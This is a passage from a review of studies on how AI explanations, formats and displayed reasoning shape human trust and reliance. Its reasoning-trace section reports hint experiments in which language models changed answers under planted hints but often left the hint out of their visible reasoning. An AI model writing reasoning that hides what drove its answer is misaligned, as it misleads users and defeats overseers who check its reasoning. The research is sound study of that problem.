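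The review by Raees and Papangelis found less favourable results for reliance. Explanations that listed influential inputs or showed similar examples were among the measures that did not affect whether people followed the AI appropriately. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were not experts in the task, so the review provides little evidence about professionals.

### When stated trust and behaviour part

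Trust can fall without any change in reliance. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person did one task with ordinary source citations and another with the PaperTrail tool, which splits the model's answers into claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail.

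To measure reliance, the researchers compared each draft with the edited version:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer version)

Someone who changed nothing would score 1. The average was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With citations, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail this correlation disappeared.

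More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more. PaperTrail was also harder to use. Participants may have become more sceptical but lacked the time to act on their doubts. However, the measure counts words, not corrections, so someone who fixed the one false figure in a draft would appear to have relied on the draft almost completely. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

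In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with an AI, people who trusted the system more followed its advice more often. They also used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant said they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. If this is typical, an explanation that raises trust could lead people to skip the evidence that would expose a mistake, though correlations can't establish that.

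Trust can also stay the same when it should fall. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI's answers to questions in several subjects, 10 of them right and 30 wrong, each with an explanation arguing for it. People rated their trust in each answer and said what they based the rating on. They based about 65 per cent of their ratings on the explanation, for right and wrong answers alike. Those ratings averaged 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

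People who judged by the explanation apparently couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, while those who knew something about the subject could. But the second group may have answered easier questions, because participants chose their own reasons. Fan and colleagues also measured stated trust, not decisions, and PaperTrail shows that the two can differ widely.

Explanations can make trust more accurate when they truthfully reveal a weakness. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. Participants favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The explanations included explicit warnings that a weak answer had no traceable source or might be missing important points. Few commercial systems give such warnings. Only 21 people took part, and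 some still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what people type but not what they believe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined about 369,000 user replies to checkable statements by chatbots. A language model classified 28.7 per cent of the replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. In the rest, users did not visibly challenge the answer, but some may have checked it elsewhere, and many of the answers may have been right. About 32 per cent of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3 per cent contained a written-out web address.

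### Whether explanations should raise trust

The argument for raising trust is that people do worse when they ignore good advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who worked with an AI that was better at the task than they were performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. They would have done better if they had overruled it less often. A hospital with an accurate diagnostic system and sceptical doctors may reasonably want an explanation that persuades the doctors to trust it.

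An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept an AI system works just as well for a bad system, and a company that sells the system has an interest in acceptance either way. Atf and Lewis describe a distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected facts to instil trust, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. They also quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may create distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". The American defence research agency DARPA took a similar view in 2016, when it launched its explainable AI programme so that users would "appropriately trust" AI systems.

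Making trust accurate is the better goal, because it doesn't depend on the system being good. But trust that matches the system's overall accuracy isn't enough, because users also need to tell which answers deserve it. Suppose an officer knows that the model is right 80 per cent of the time and so accepts 80 per cent of its answers, chosen at random. He would make 68 correct decisions in 100 (64 by accepting right answers and 4 by rejecting wrong ones), fewer than the officers who had no explanation. Explanations would have to help him tell right answers from wrong ones, and when they help people catch mistakes is a separate question.

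Atf and Lewis would prefer designers to work on trustworthiness rather than trust, because designers control only trustworthiness. The bank example supports them. If the bank kept its first explanation but replaced a model that is right half the time with one that is right 80 per cent of the time, correct decisions would rise from 55 to 79 in 100, a larger gain than either explanation produces with either model. But people may ignore a trustworthy system, as the paper mill operators did.

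Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Most experiments measure it by the outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as overreliance. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, describe an alternative from Fok and Weld, who judge reliance by what the person could expect. By this standard, an unsure person who is right 60 per cent of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong. Passi and colleagues consider this standard better suited to generative AI, whose answers are often partly right or hard to check.

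By the second standard, an officer who is less accurate than the model and can't spot its mistakes relies on it appropriately if he accepts all its outputs. That is reasonable for the officer, but a bank that employs him to catch the model's mistakes would then have nobody doing so.

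## How format changes perceived understanding and trust

A bank that has decided what to tell its officers about a model still has to decide how to present that information. It could show the formula or only the score, add a paragraph to a chart, choose a warm or a neutral tone, or let officers try out changes. Any of these choices might affect how well officers think they understand the model and how much they trust it, even though the model and its advice stay the same.

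To measure the effect of an explanation's format, researchers have to hold its length and content constant, which is difficult. A paragraph is usually longer than the labels on a chart and often contains facts that the chart leaves out. If users trust the AI more after reading the paragraph than after seeing the chart, the cause could be the words, the length or the extra facts.

### Showing or hiding the arithmetic

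Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to changing one thing at a time. In their four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price for nearly every apartment. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and its arithmetic was either visible or hidden. The two-input version was

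price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

To see whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People without a model thought it was worth much less.

The approximate effect sizes below follow from the published test statistics and group sizes, and are in standard deviations:

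| Effect | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of the model's output when it had two visible inputs | 0.9 | 1.0 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Difference in following the model on ordinary apartments (two visible inputs or eight hidden ones) | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Not tested |
| Less correction of the three-bathroom price when the arithmetic was visible | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

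The short visible formula made the model much easier to predict, but it didn't make people follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's. Even in the first experiment, where people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model, their estimates came no closer to its predictions.

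Showing people the arithmetic did modest harm. In the first experiment, people who saw it stayed about $37,000 closer to the mistaken price of roughly $1.5 million. In the second, which divided all prices by ten to match typical American homes, they stayed about $6,700 closer to a mistaken price of roughly $150,000. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

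The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which people priced all the apartments themselves before they learned that a model existed. They may have noticed the odd apartment while they had nothing else to look at. In the same experiment, telling some participants that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference to how closely they followed the predictions.

The fourth experiment tested a remedy. Half of the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asking them to take this into account. The message improved people's corrections of the model by about a third of a standard deviation. For the 726-square-foot apartment, it also reduced the gap between visible and hidden arithmetic from 0.37 to zero. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap fell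 from 0.35 to 0.16. Both the remaining gap and the decrease could be due to chance, so the evidence for the remedy is weaker there.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. The visible eight-input model, which showed the most numbers, had the worst results on ordinary apartments, which supports their view. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, whose formula has just three numbers. Perhaps people accepted the price because they could see how it added up. A loan officer might likewise check that 2 × 1 + 9 = 11 and not notice that the applicant had left the savings box empty. A message about the unusual layout would help with either problem, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

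The researchers recommend that designers hide a model's internals until users ask for them, warn users about unusual cases, and ask users to make their own estimate first. The fourth experiment supports the warnings, and the third gives some support to estimating first. Participants could not choose when to see the formula, so the experiments did not test the advice to hide it until users ask.

### Adding a paragraph to a chart

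Many explanations of AI are charts that take practice to read, and a language model can now describe them in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help. The study showed 128 people charts from seven settings, including credit risk, bike rental and factory inspection. Each person saw the full set of seven charts twice, once without text and once with descriptions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and which version came first varied between people. After each chart, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model being explained works and one about trusting its prediction.

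| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Average ratings of understanding and trust both rose in all seven settings. The gains were 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes, respectively. An earlier run with 63 other people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30 points. The finding that the text raised people's ratings is therefore fairly secure.

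Truss and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model better. They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that doesn't:

total effect on trust = *a* × *b* + *c*′

0.255 = 0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016

Here *a* is the rise in perceived understanding, *b* is how much more a person's trust rose for each extra point of perceived understanding, and *c*′ is the part of the rise in trust that perceived understanding doesn't account for. Perceived understanding accounts for about 94 per cent of the rise in trust, and *c*′ is indistinguishable from zero.

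That describes how the ratings moved together but doesn't establish a cause. The researchers varied the text but didn't separately vary how well people felt they understood. Someone who liked the text might have rated both statements higher. Trust could also have come first, since people may feel they understand a system they have decided to believe. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, if we swap the two variables, trust "accounts for" about two-thirds of the rise in perceived understanding, so we can't tell from the figures alone which order is right.

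The text also did more than describe the charts. The instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol were to "include any relevant accuracy improvements" from the original research and to present the chart as a support for human decisions. The published example, which accompanies a heatmap of a circuit board, ends by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. Readers could reasonably trust a system more after learning this, but then the text would partly be an advertisement. The circuit board setting also had the largest gain in perceived understanding (0.53 points), although the differences between settings could be due to chance.

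Another doubt is that many participants can't have read the whole circuit-board text. It is about 200 words long, which takes most adults most of a minute to read, but half of the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. They were slightly quicker than with the chart alone. In the earlier run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, so some of them probably did read the text.

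Simply seeing an explanation may therefore have raised some of the ratings, as it seemed to in the nutrition app with empty explanations. However, the gains were slightly larger after excluding the 53 of 128 participants who failed at least one of three attention and honesty checks. Researchers could test whether the content matters by showing some people a paragraph of the same length that describes a different chart. If ratings rose just as much, the content could not be the reason.

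Neither run tested what people had understood or whether they would follow a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text might have produced only an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and tests of error detection before anyone relies on such text in high-stakes settings. They also point out that the text can be wrong because the chart misrepresents the model or because the language model misreads the chart. A reader who found the chart too difficult would have trouble noticing that the language model had misread it.

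### Length and polish

Language models tend to write at length, and users may take length as a sign of quality. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from either a language model or another person. The model's messages were roughly four times as long, and participants rated the model more persuasive and more reliable. But the two kinds of adviser differed in much more than length, and the number of messages in a conversation was unrelated to whether the adviser succeeded.

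Length is hard to separate from wording. Marusich and colleagues cite Pauli and colleagues, who found that asking a language model for a more persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and that limiting length can make the text less persuasive. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people shown a language model's explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy. That result fits the idea that explanatory text of any kind raises confidence. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare short and long explanations that contain the same information.

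Polishing a text can make it seem more credible without adding any evidence. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts about scientific findings through a long chain of AI rewrites, then showed people either the original or the final version. Average credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for one text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the other. One original was full of hedges, and the rewriting tended to make such language more assertive. Readers still thought the rewritten version's level of confidence was more appropriate than the original's.

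This result is worrying for explanations of AI, because a careful explanation often needs hedges. "Savings probably did most to raise your score" might be the strongest claim a method can support, and a language model asked to tidy the sentence could drop "probably". However, the rewriting had less effect on what people said they would do than on how credible they found the text.

### Stories, persuasion and tone

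A language model can also turn a feature attribution into a story about the case. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who had a language model write such stories from SHAP values and from counterfactuals. Members of the public found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93 per cent of cases for SHAP and 90 per cent for counterfactuals. People given the SHAP stories also tended to do much better when tested on their understanding of the model's reasoning. This is better evidence for adding words to explanations than the ratings Truss and colleagues collected, because the experiment tested what people understood. The stories did not affect whether people's own decisions agreed with the AI's.

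In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. They kept the AI's predictions nearly identical across the styles, and the texts had similar average lengths and reading levels. The words appeared one after another, as in a chatbot, and people could not answer until the text was complete. Explanations of any style left accuracy about the same, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction.

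The effects were small. Differences between the bare prediction and the three styles accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI, and less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. About 31 per cent of people who saw the bare prediction or the neutral text were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw either persuasive style, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

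People took much longer to decide after reading the most persuasive text, even though the clock started only once all the words had appeared. They may have been puzzling over its exaggerated and manipulative language. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a strong argument in sober language would have had. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they had repeated chances to notice that the AI was often wrong. Bank loan officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so they could remain persuaded for longer.

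Studies have reached different conclusions about how a chatbot's friendliness affects users' acceptance of its errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had tools for checking facts. Some participants always checked and others never did. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and concluded that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false statements. Warmth and politeness are different, since a polite system can be reserved. Designers can't assume that a pleasant manner will consistently raise or lower reliance.

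### Numbers, ranges and pictures

A counterfactual explanation can give a single value or a range. A range covers more cases, so users might learn more about the model from it.

In the house-price experiment described earlier, Röber and colleagues compared counterfactuals that gave ranges with ones that gave single values. Both kinds described houses that the AI would price €50,000 lower, and both had the same limits on which facts could change. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced people's errors in estimating true prices by 0.16 standardised units, single values by 0.12 and importance scores by 0.10. Only the reduction from ranges was statistically significant, and the differences between the three were much too small to be reliable. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

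In the last part of the experiment, people chose whether they or the AI would estimate each price. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations, but only when they could see all ten facts about the house. When the screen hid three of the facts, most people in every group chose the AI, and the explanations made no significant difference. Relying more on the AI probably helped, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so we don't know whether ranges would also have led people to rely on a bad model.

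Röber and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see the explanations as sentences, tables or pictures. Ranges still had an advantage over no explanation after the researchers controlled for display style. They did not report which style worked best, though the experiment was well designed to find out.

A small change in display may matter little. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated a chatbot's answers as almost equally accurate whether its confidence appeared as a bubble or a percentage (3.66 in both cases). But numbers can impress people who don't know what they mean. Truss and colleagues cite Ehsan and colleagues (2024), who found that people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Our applicant might find "savings +4" more convincing than "your savings helped" even if she didn't know what the 4 measured.

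### Letting people ask questions

An interactive explanation lets people choose what to find out. An applicant could change her savings on the screen and see how the score changes, instead of reading one counterfactual. This should suit people better than a fixed explanation, because each person has different questions, but it requires them to know what to ask.

Evidence that interaction raises trust is limited. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used a loan-approval game with two AI advisers, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important inputs, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation in context, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that participants could query.

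Only 15 people took part, so each average in this steady rise comes from about four of them. Sunny reports that the differences are statistically significant. But if the published spreads describe differences between people, the usual test shows that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in ten, and researchers normally require less than one in twenty. Counting each person's ratings of the two advisers as if they came from separate people would make the result pass, but it would also exaggerate the amount of evidence.

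Even if trust reliably rises, it may not be warranted. Sunny reports that participants were more accepting of the inaccurate adviser when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and that they often treated understandable decisions as fair ones. A bank could exploit that tendency by adding sliders to a poor model. The loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues was also interactive, but it had no comparison group with a fixed explanation, so it can't show whether the interaction helped.

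### Experts and novices

In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people who said they seldom used tools for explaining AI gained most from the text, probably because they had more to learn from a description of the chart. The hardest chart to understand, which plots every case in a dataset as a coloured dot, also had one of the largest gains. But people who already rate their understanding at 4 or 5 have little room to go higher, so the pattern could partly reflect the limits of the scale. The measure of experience is also doubtful. In a sample meant to represent ordinary users, 59 per cent said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which suggests that many took the question to be about chatbots.

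By contrast, people who used AI more often in daily life gained more trust from the text, and so did people with more education. Trust rose by 0.42 points among those with at least a master's degree and by 0.16 among the rest, although the two groups' gains in perceived understanding did not differ reliably. These comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that educated users will be harder to persuade to trust an AI.

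Sunny reports that explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better matched the quality of the two advisers. The paper gives no figures for this. Its 15 participants were spread over three levels of experience and four kinds of explanation, so some combinations would have had one person or none.

Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of AI. The participants who priced apartments were members of the public, and an estate agent would probably have noticed a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms without a message in red. Similarly, experts were the only group not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Seeing the model's arithmetic might therefore do estate agents less harm, but this is only a guess, because nobody has yet repeated the apartment experiments with them.

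## What happens when users see an AI's reasoning

Many chatbots now display text about their reasoning before they answer. A loan officer who asks one to assess an application might see several paragraphs before the recommendation. This text seems to come from the AI's own work on the question, unlike a chart or story that a separate method produces afterwards, so the officer may take it for a record of why the AI made its recommendation.

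### Traces, summaries and justifications

The reasoning shown to a user could be the model's raw trace, a summary of it, or a justification written after the decision. For example, a language model might assess an application with an attached note saying the branch manager hopes to approve it. The raw trace might work through the applicant's income and savings, mention the note, and settle on approval. A summary, often written by a different model, shortens the trace and could leave out the note. To produce a justification, a model reads the application and the word "approve" and writes a case for approving, perhaps without ever seeing the trace. Only the raw trace could have influenced the decision.

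Users of the leading commercial models rarely see a model's raw reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to developers, but Claude 4 models return summaries. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary. With Anthropic's recent models, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, but its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, show theirs.

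Outside researchers therefore study raw reasoning traces mostly in open-weight models, whose parameters are public. These results may not apply to the newest commercial models and don't show what a summary leaves out.

### A hint experiment, step by step

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's step-by-step reasoning can omit what drove its answer. When they added misleading hints to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, the models changed their answers but rarely mentioned the hints in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on two reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

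Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended these tests to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One version of the experiment works like this:

1. A model answers a question with four options. Suppose it picks B.
2. The model gets the same question again, with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. D is wrong, and the researcher chose it at random from the wrong options.
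3. If the model now picks D, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. Another language model reads the trace and judges whether it treats the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Across five kinds of written hint, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Traces acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key 79 per cent of the time, a hint giving the professor's opinion 54 per cent of the time, and a false claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36 per cent of the time.

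Some of the unacknowledged hints may not have influenced the model. A model that is unsure of an answer might switch after any change to the question, and Young ran each version only once. Reordering the options to put the wrong answer first produced a switch to that answer in about 3 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent for the claim about an earlier conversation. If chance caused some of the switches after that claim, the true rate of acknowledgement for that hint is higher than 36 per cent.

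All these hints also pointed to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model's reasoning may therefore mention suspicious information but leave out ordinary influences on its answer.

Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to find out about the hint than those who also read the reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and give conclusions rather than everything the model considered.

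### One set of traces, three scores

The faithfulness rate depends heavily on who judges the traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. These are the percentages that each judge called faithful:

| Judge | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4 | 91.6 | 97.5 | 66.5 |
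| Same search, then a vote by three language models on the rest | 82.6 | 94.8 | 98.9 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 81.0 |

The combined method ranks Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B as ninth, while Claude ranks them seventh and third, respectively.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A trace might mention the professor's opinion, work through the question, and give other reasons for choosing D. A phrase search counts that as faithful because the trace mentions the professor. Claude was instructed to count it only if the answer depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the combined method classified 97 per cent of traces as faithful, while Claude classified 54 per cent as faithful. This is a problem of construct validity, since the judges measure different things under one name. Young compared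 the judges with each other but not with human readers, so the results don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The difference between DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent in the 2025 study and its 75 per cent in Young's is therefore not evidence that traces are becoming more faithful. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. Both studies found that traces often leave out something that influenced the answer.

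### Influences that nobody planted

Hint experiments test for one influence the researchers already know about. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary requests and edited the requests to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code labelled its two inputs "max" and "min", but its arithmetic could produce numbers larger than "max". Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30.

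In that case, Gemma answered without a reasoning trace. When the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, including some cases of unfaithful reasoning. Traces can therefore omit influences on a model's behaviour in everyday use, though these cases don't show how often this happens.

Karvonen and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on hint tests to measure progress. They cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only two on a more general set of questions.

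A faithful reasoning trace can still lead to a wrong answer, because the trace may accurately report bad reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) introduces a measure of how much an answer depends on the steps that should support it. Models were more uncertain about answers with unfaithful reasoning, but faithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Users would therefore have to check an answer even if they knew the trace was faithful.

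### What readers take from a trace

Readers can also misunderstand how a model used its own trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that two models had written for simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the removed sentence had influenced it:

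*s*_c → *s*_t if and only if *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*_t₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same steps without *s*_c)

Here *M* gives the model's next sentence, *q* is the problem, *s*_c is the earlier sentence and *s*_t the later one, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences in an AI's reasoning had influenced a later one. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though most readers would probably choose the sentence that restates the problem. Without that remark, the model began to plan its approach instead of stating the distance.

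Removing the remark changed the next sentence, but the model might still have used the 60 metres a line later and reached the same total. The experiment shows that people can't predict how one sentence leads to another, but they may still understand which facts the final answer depends on, which is mostly what a loan officer cares about.

Some displays of "thinking" contain no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people describe a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Before its advice appeared, some participants saw five seconds of text about its intentions, such as offering a safe and supportive environment or relying on evidence and psychological research. The chatbot's instructions for generating advice were the same in every group. Participants described the chatbot with supportive text as warm and caring, and the one that mentioned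 expertise as competent and trustworthy. Those who saw no such text found it less engaged. As with the empty explanations in the nutrition app, people responded to a display that contained no information about how the system had produced its advice.

### A fact that the AI doesn't have

People who see an AI's reasoning may also give too little weight to their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They received a small payment for every correct decision.

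For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating, so a sensible participant would overrule the AI more often for these candidates.

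One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another read a brief version of its reasoning with one line of argument, and a third read an extensive version with three. Both versions were edited from the raw trace, much like the summaries in commercial products.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
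| Gain in accuracy with the extra fact (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone relied on the AI less once they had the extra fact, but people who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and improved less in accuracy, than people who didn't. Both differences were statistically significant for both the short and long versions of the reasoning. The long version didn't produce significantly more agreement with the AI than the short one.

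Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that reasoning creates excessive trust, which crowds out people's own knowledge. However, they measured reliance rather than trust, by counting how often people agreed with the AI. The effect on accuracy is also smaller than it looks. People who saw the reasoning gained less accuracy from the extra fact, but the researchers report that reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. Part of the smaller gain therefore comes from higher starting accuracy rather than from worse decisions later.

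The main finding is still well supported, because the experiment was large and preregistered, and participants made up their own minds before seeing the AI's view. However, the task was artificial and had a known formula. A real recruiter might trust their own impression of a candidate more, or be more impressed by an argument in the profession's jargon.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

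Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little to go on besides the AI, unlike those in the hiring experiment, who had a good reason to doubt it. The researchers gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgement.

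Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer, one also saw the raw trace, and one saw a summary of the trace by another model. The other two saw justifications by a third model, DeepSeek V3, which argued either for the answer or both for and against it. In the table, *d*′ measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, calculated here from the published acceptance rates. The last column shows how often people said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

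| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | Not asked |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Justification for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI's reasoning traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. Summaries and two-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that traces, like one-sided justifications, make people accept answers whether or not they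 are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong answers.

People who saw traces accepted answers more readily, whether right or wrong, than people who saw two-sided arguments. The measure of bias, *c*, which is lower when people are readier to accept, was −0.39 for traces, −0.19 for two-sided arguments and −0.18 for the answer alone. Compared with two-sided arguments, traces led people to reject about seven fewer right answers in 100 and accept about seven more wrong ones. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often would in medicine.

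These results are tentative because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. Even if we treat those judgements as independent, the margin of error for a difference in *d*′ between two groups is about ±0.5, so the whole advantage of traces over the bare answer could be due to chance. The experiment gives little support to the claim that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it doesn't establish that traces help.

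People gave the highest helpfulness ratings to a one-sided argument by a model that hadn't produced the answer, and the lowest to the text DeepSeek R1 wrote while working the answer out. One reason may be that a raw trace can be long and full of false starts, while a justification is written for a reader. People's sense that they understand an answer can therefore be a poor guide to whether the explanation came from the process that produced it.

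Readers seem to have made some use of that messiness. The published figures imply that people who called a trace helpful had accepted about 89 per cent of the right answers and 84 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with about 53 and 22 per cent when they called it unhelpful. Nearly all of the group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the traces people called unhelpful. Perhaps DeepSeek R1 wrote more confusing traces for problems it got wrong, and readers took the confusion as a warning. If so, tidying up a trace could remove a useful signal. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

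### Missing steps and confident wording

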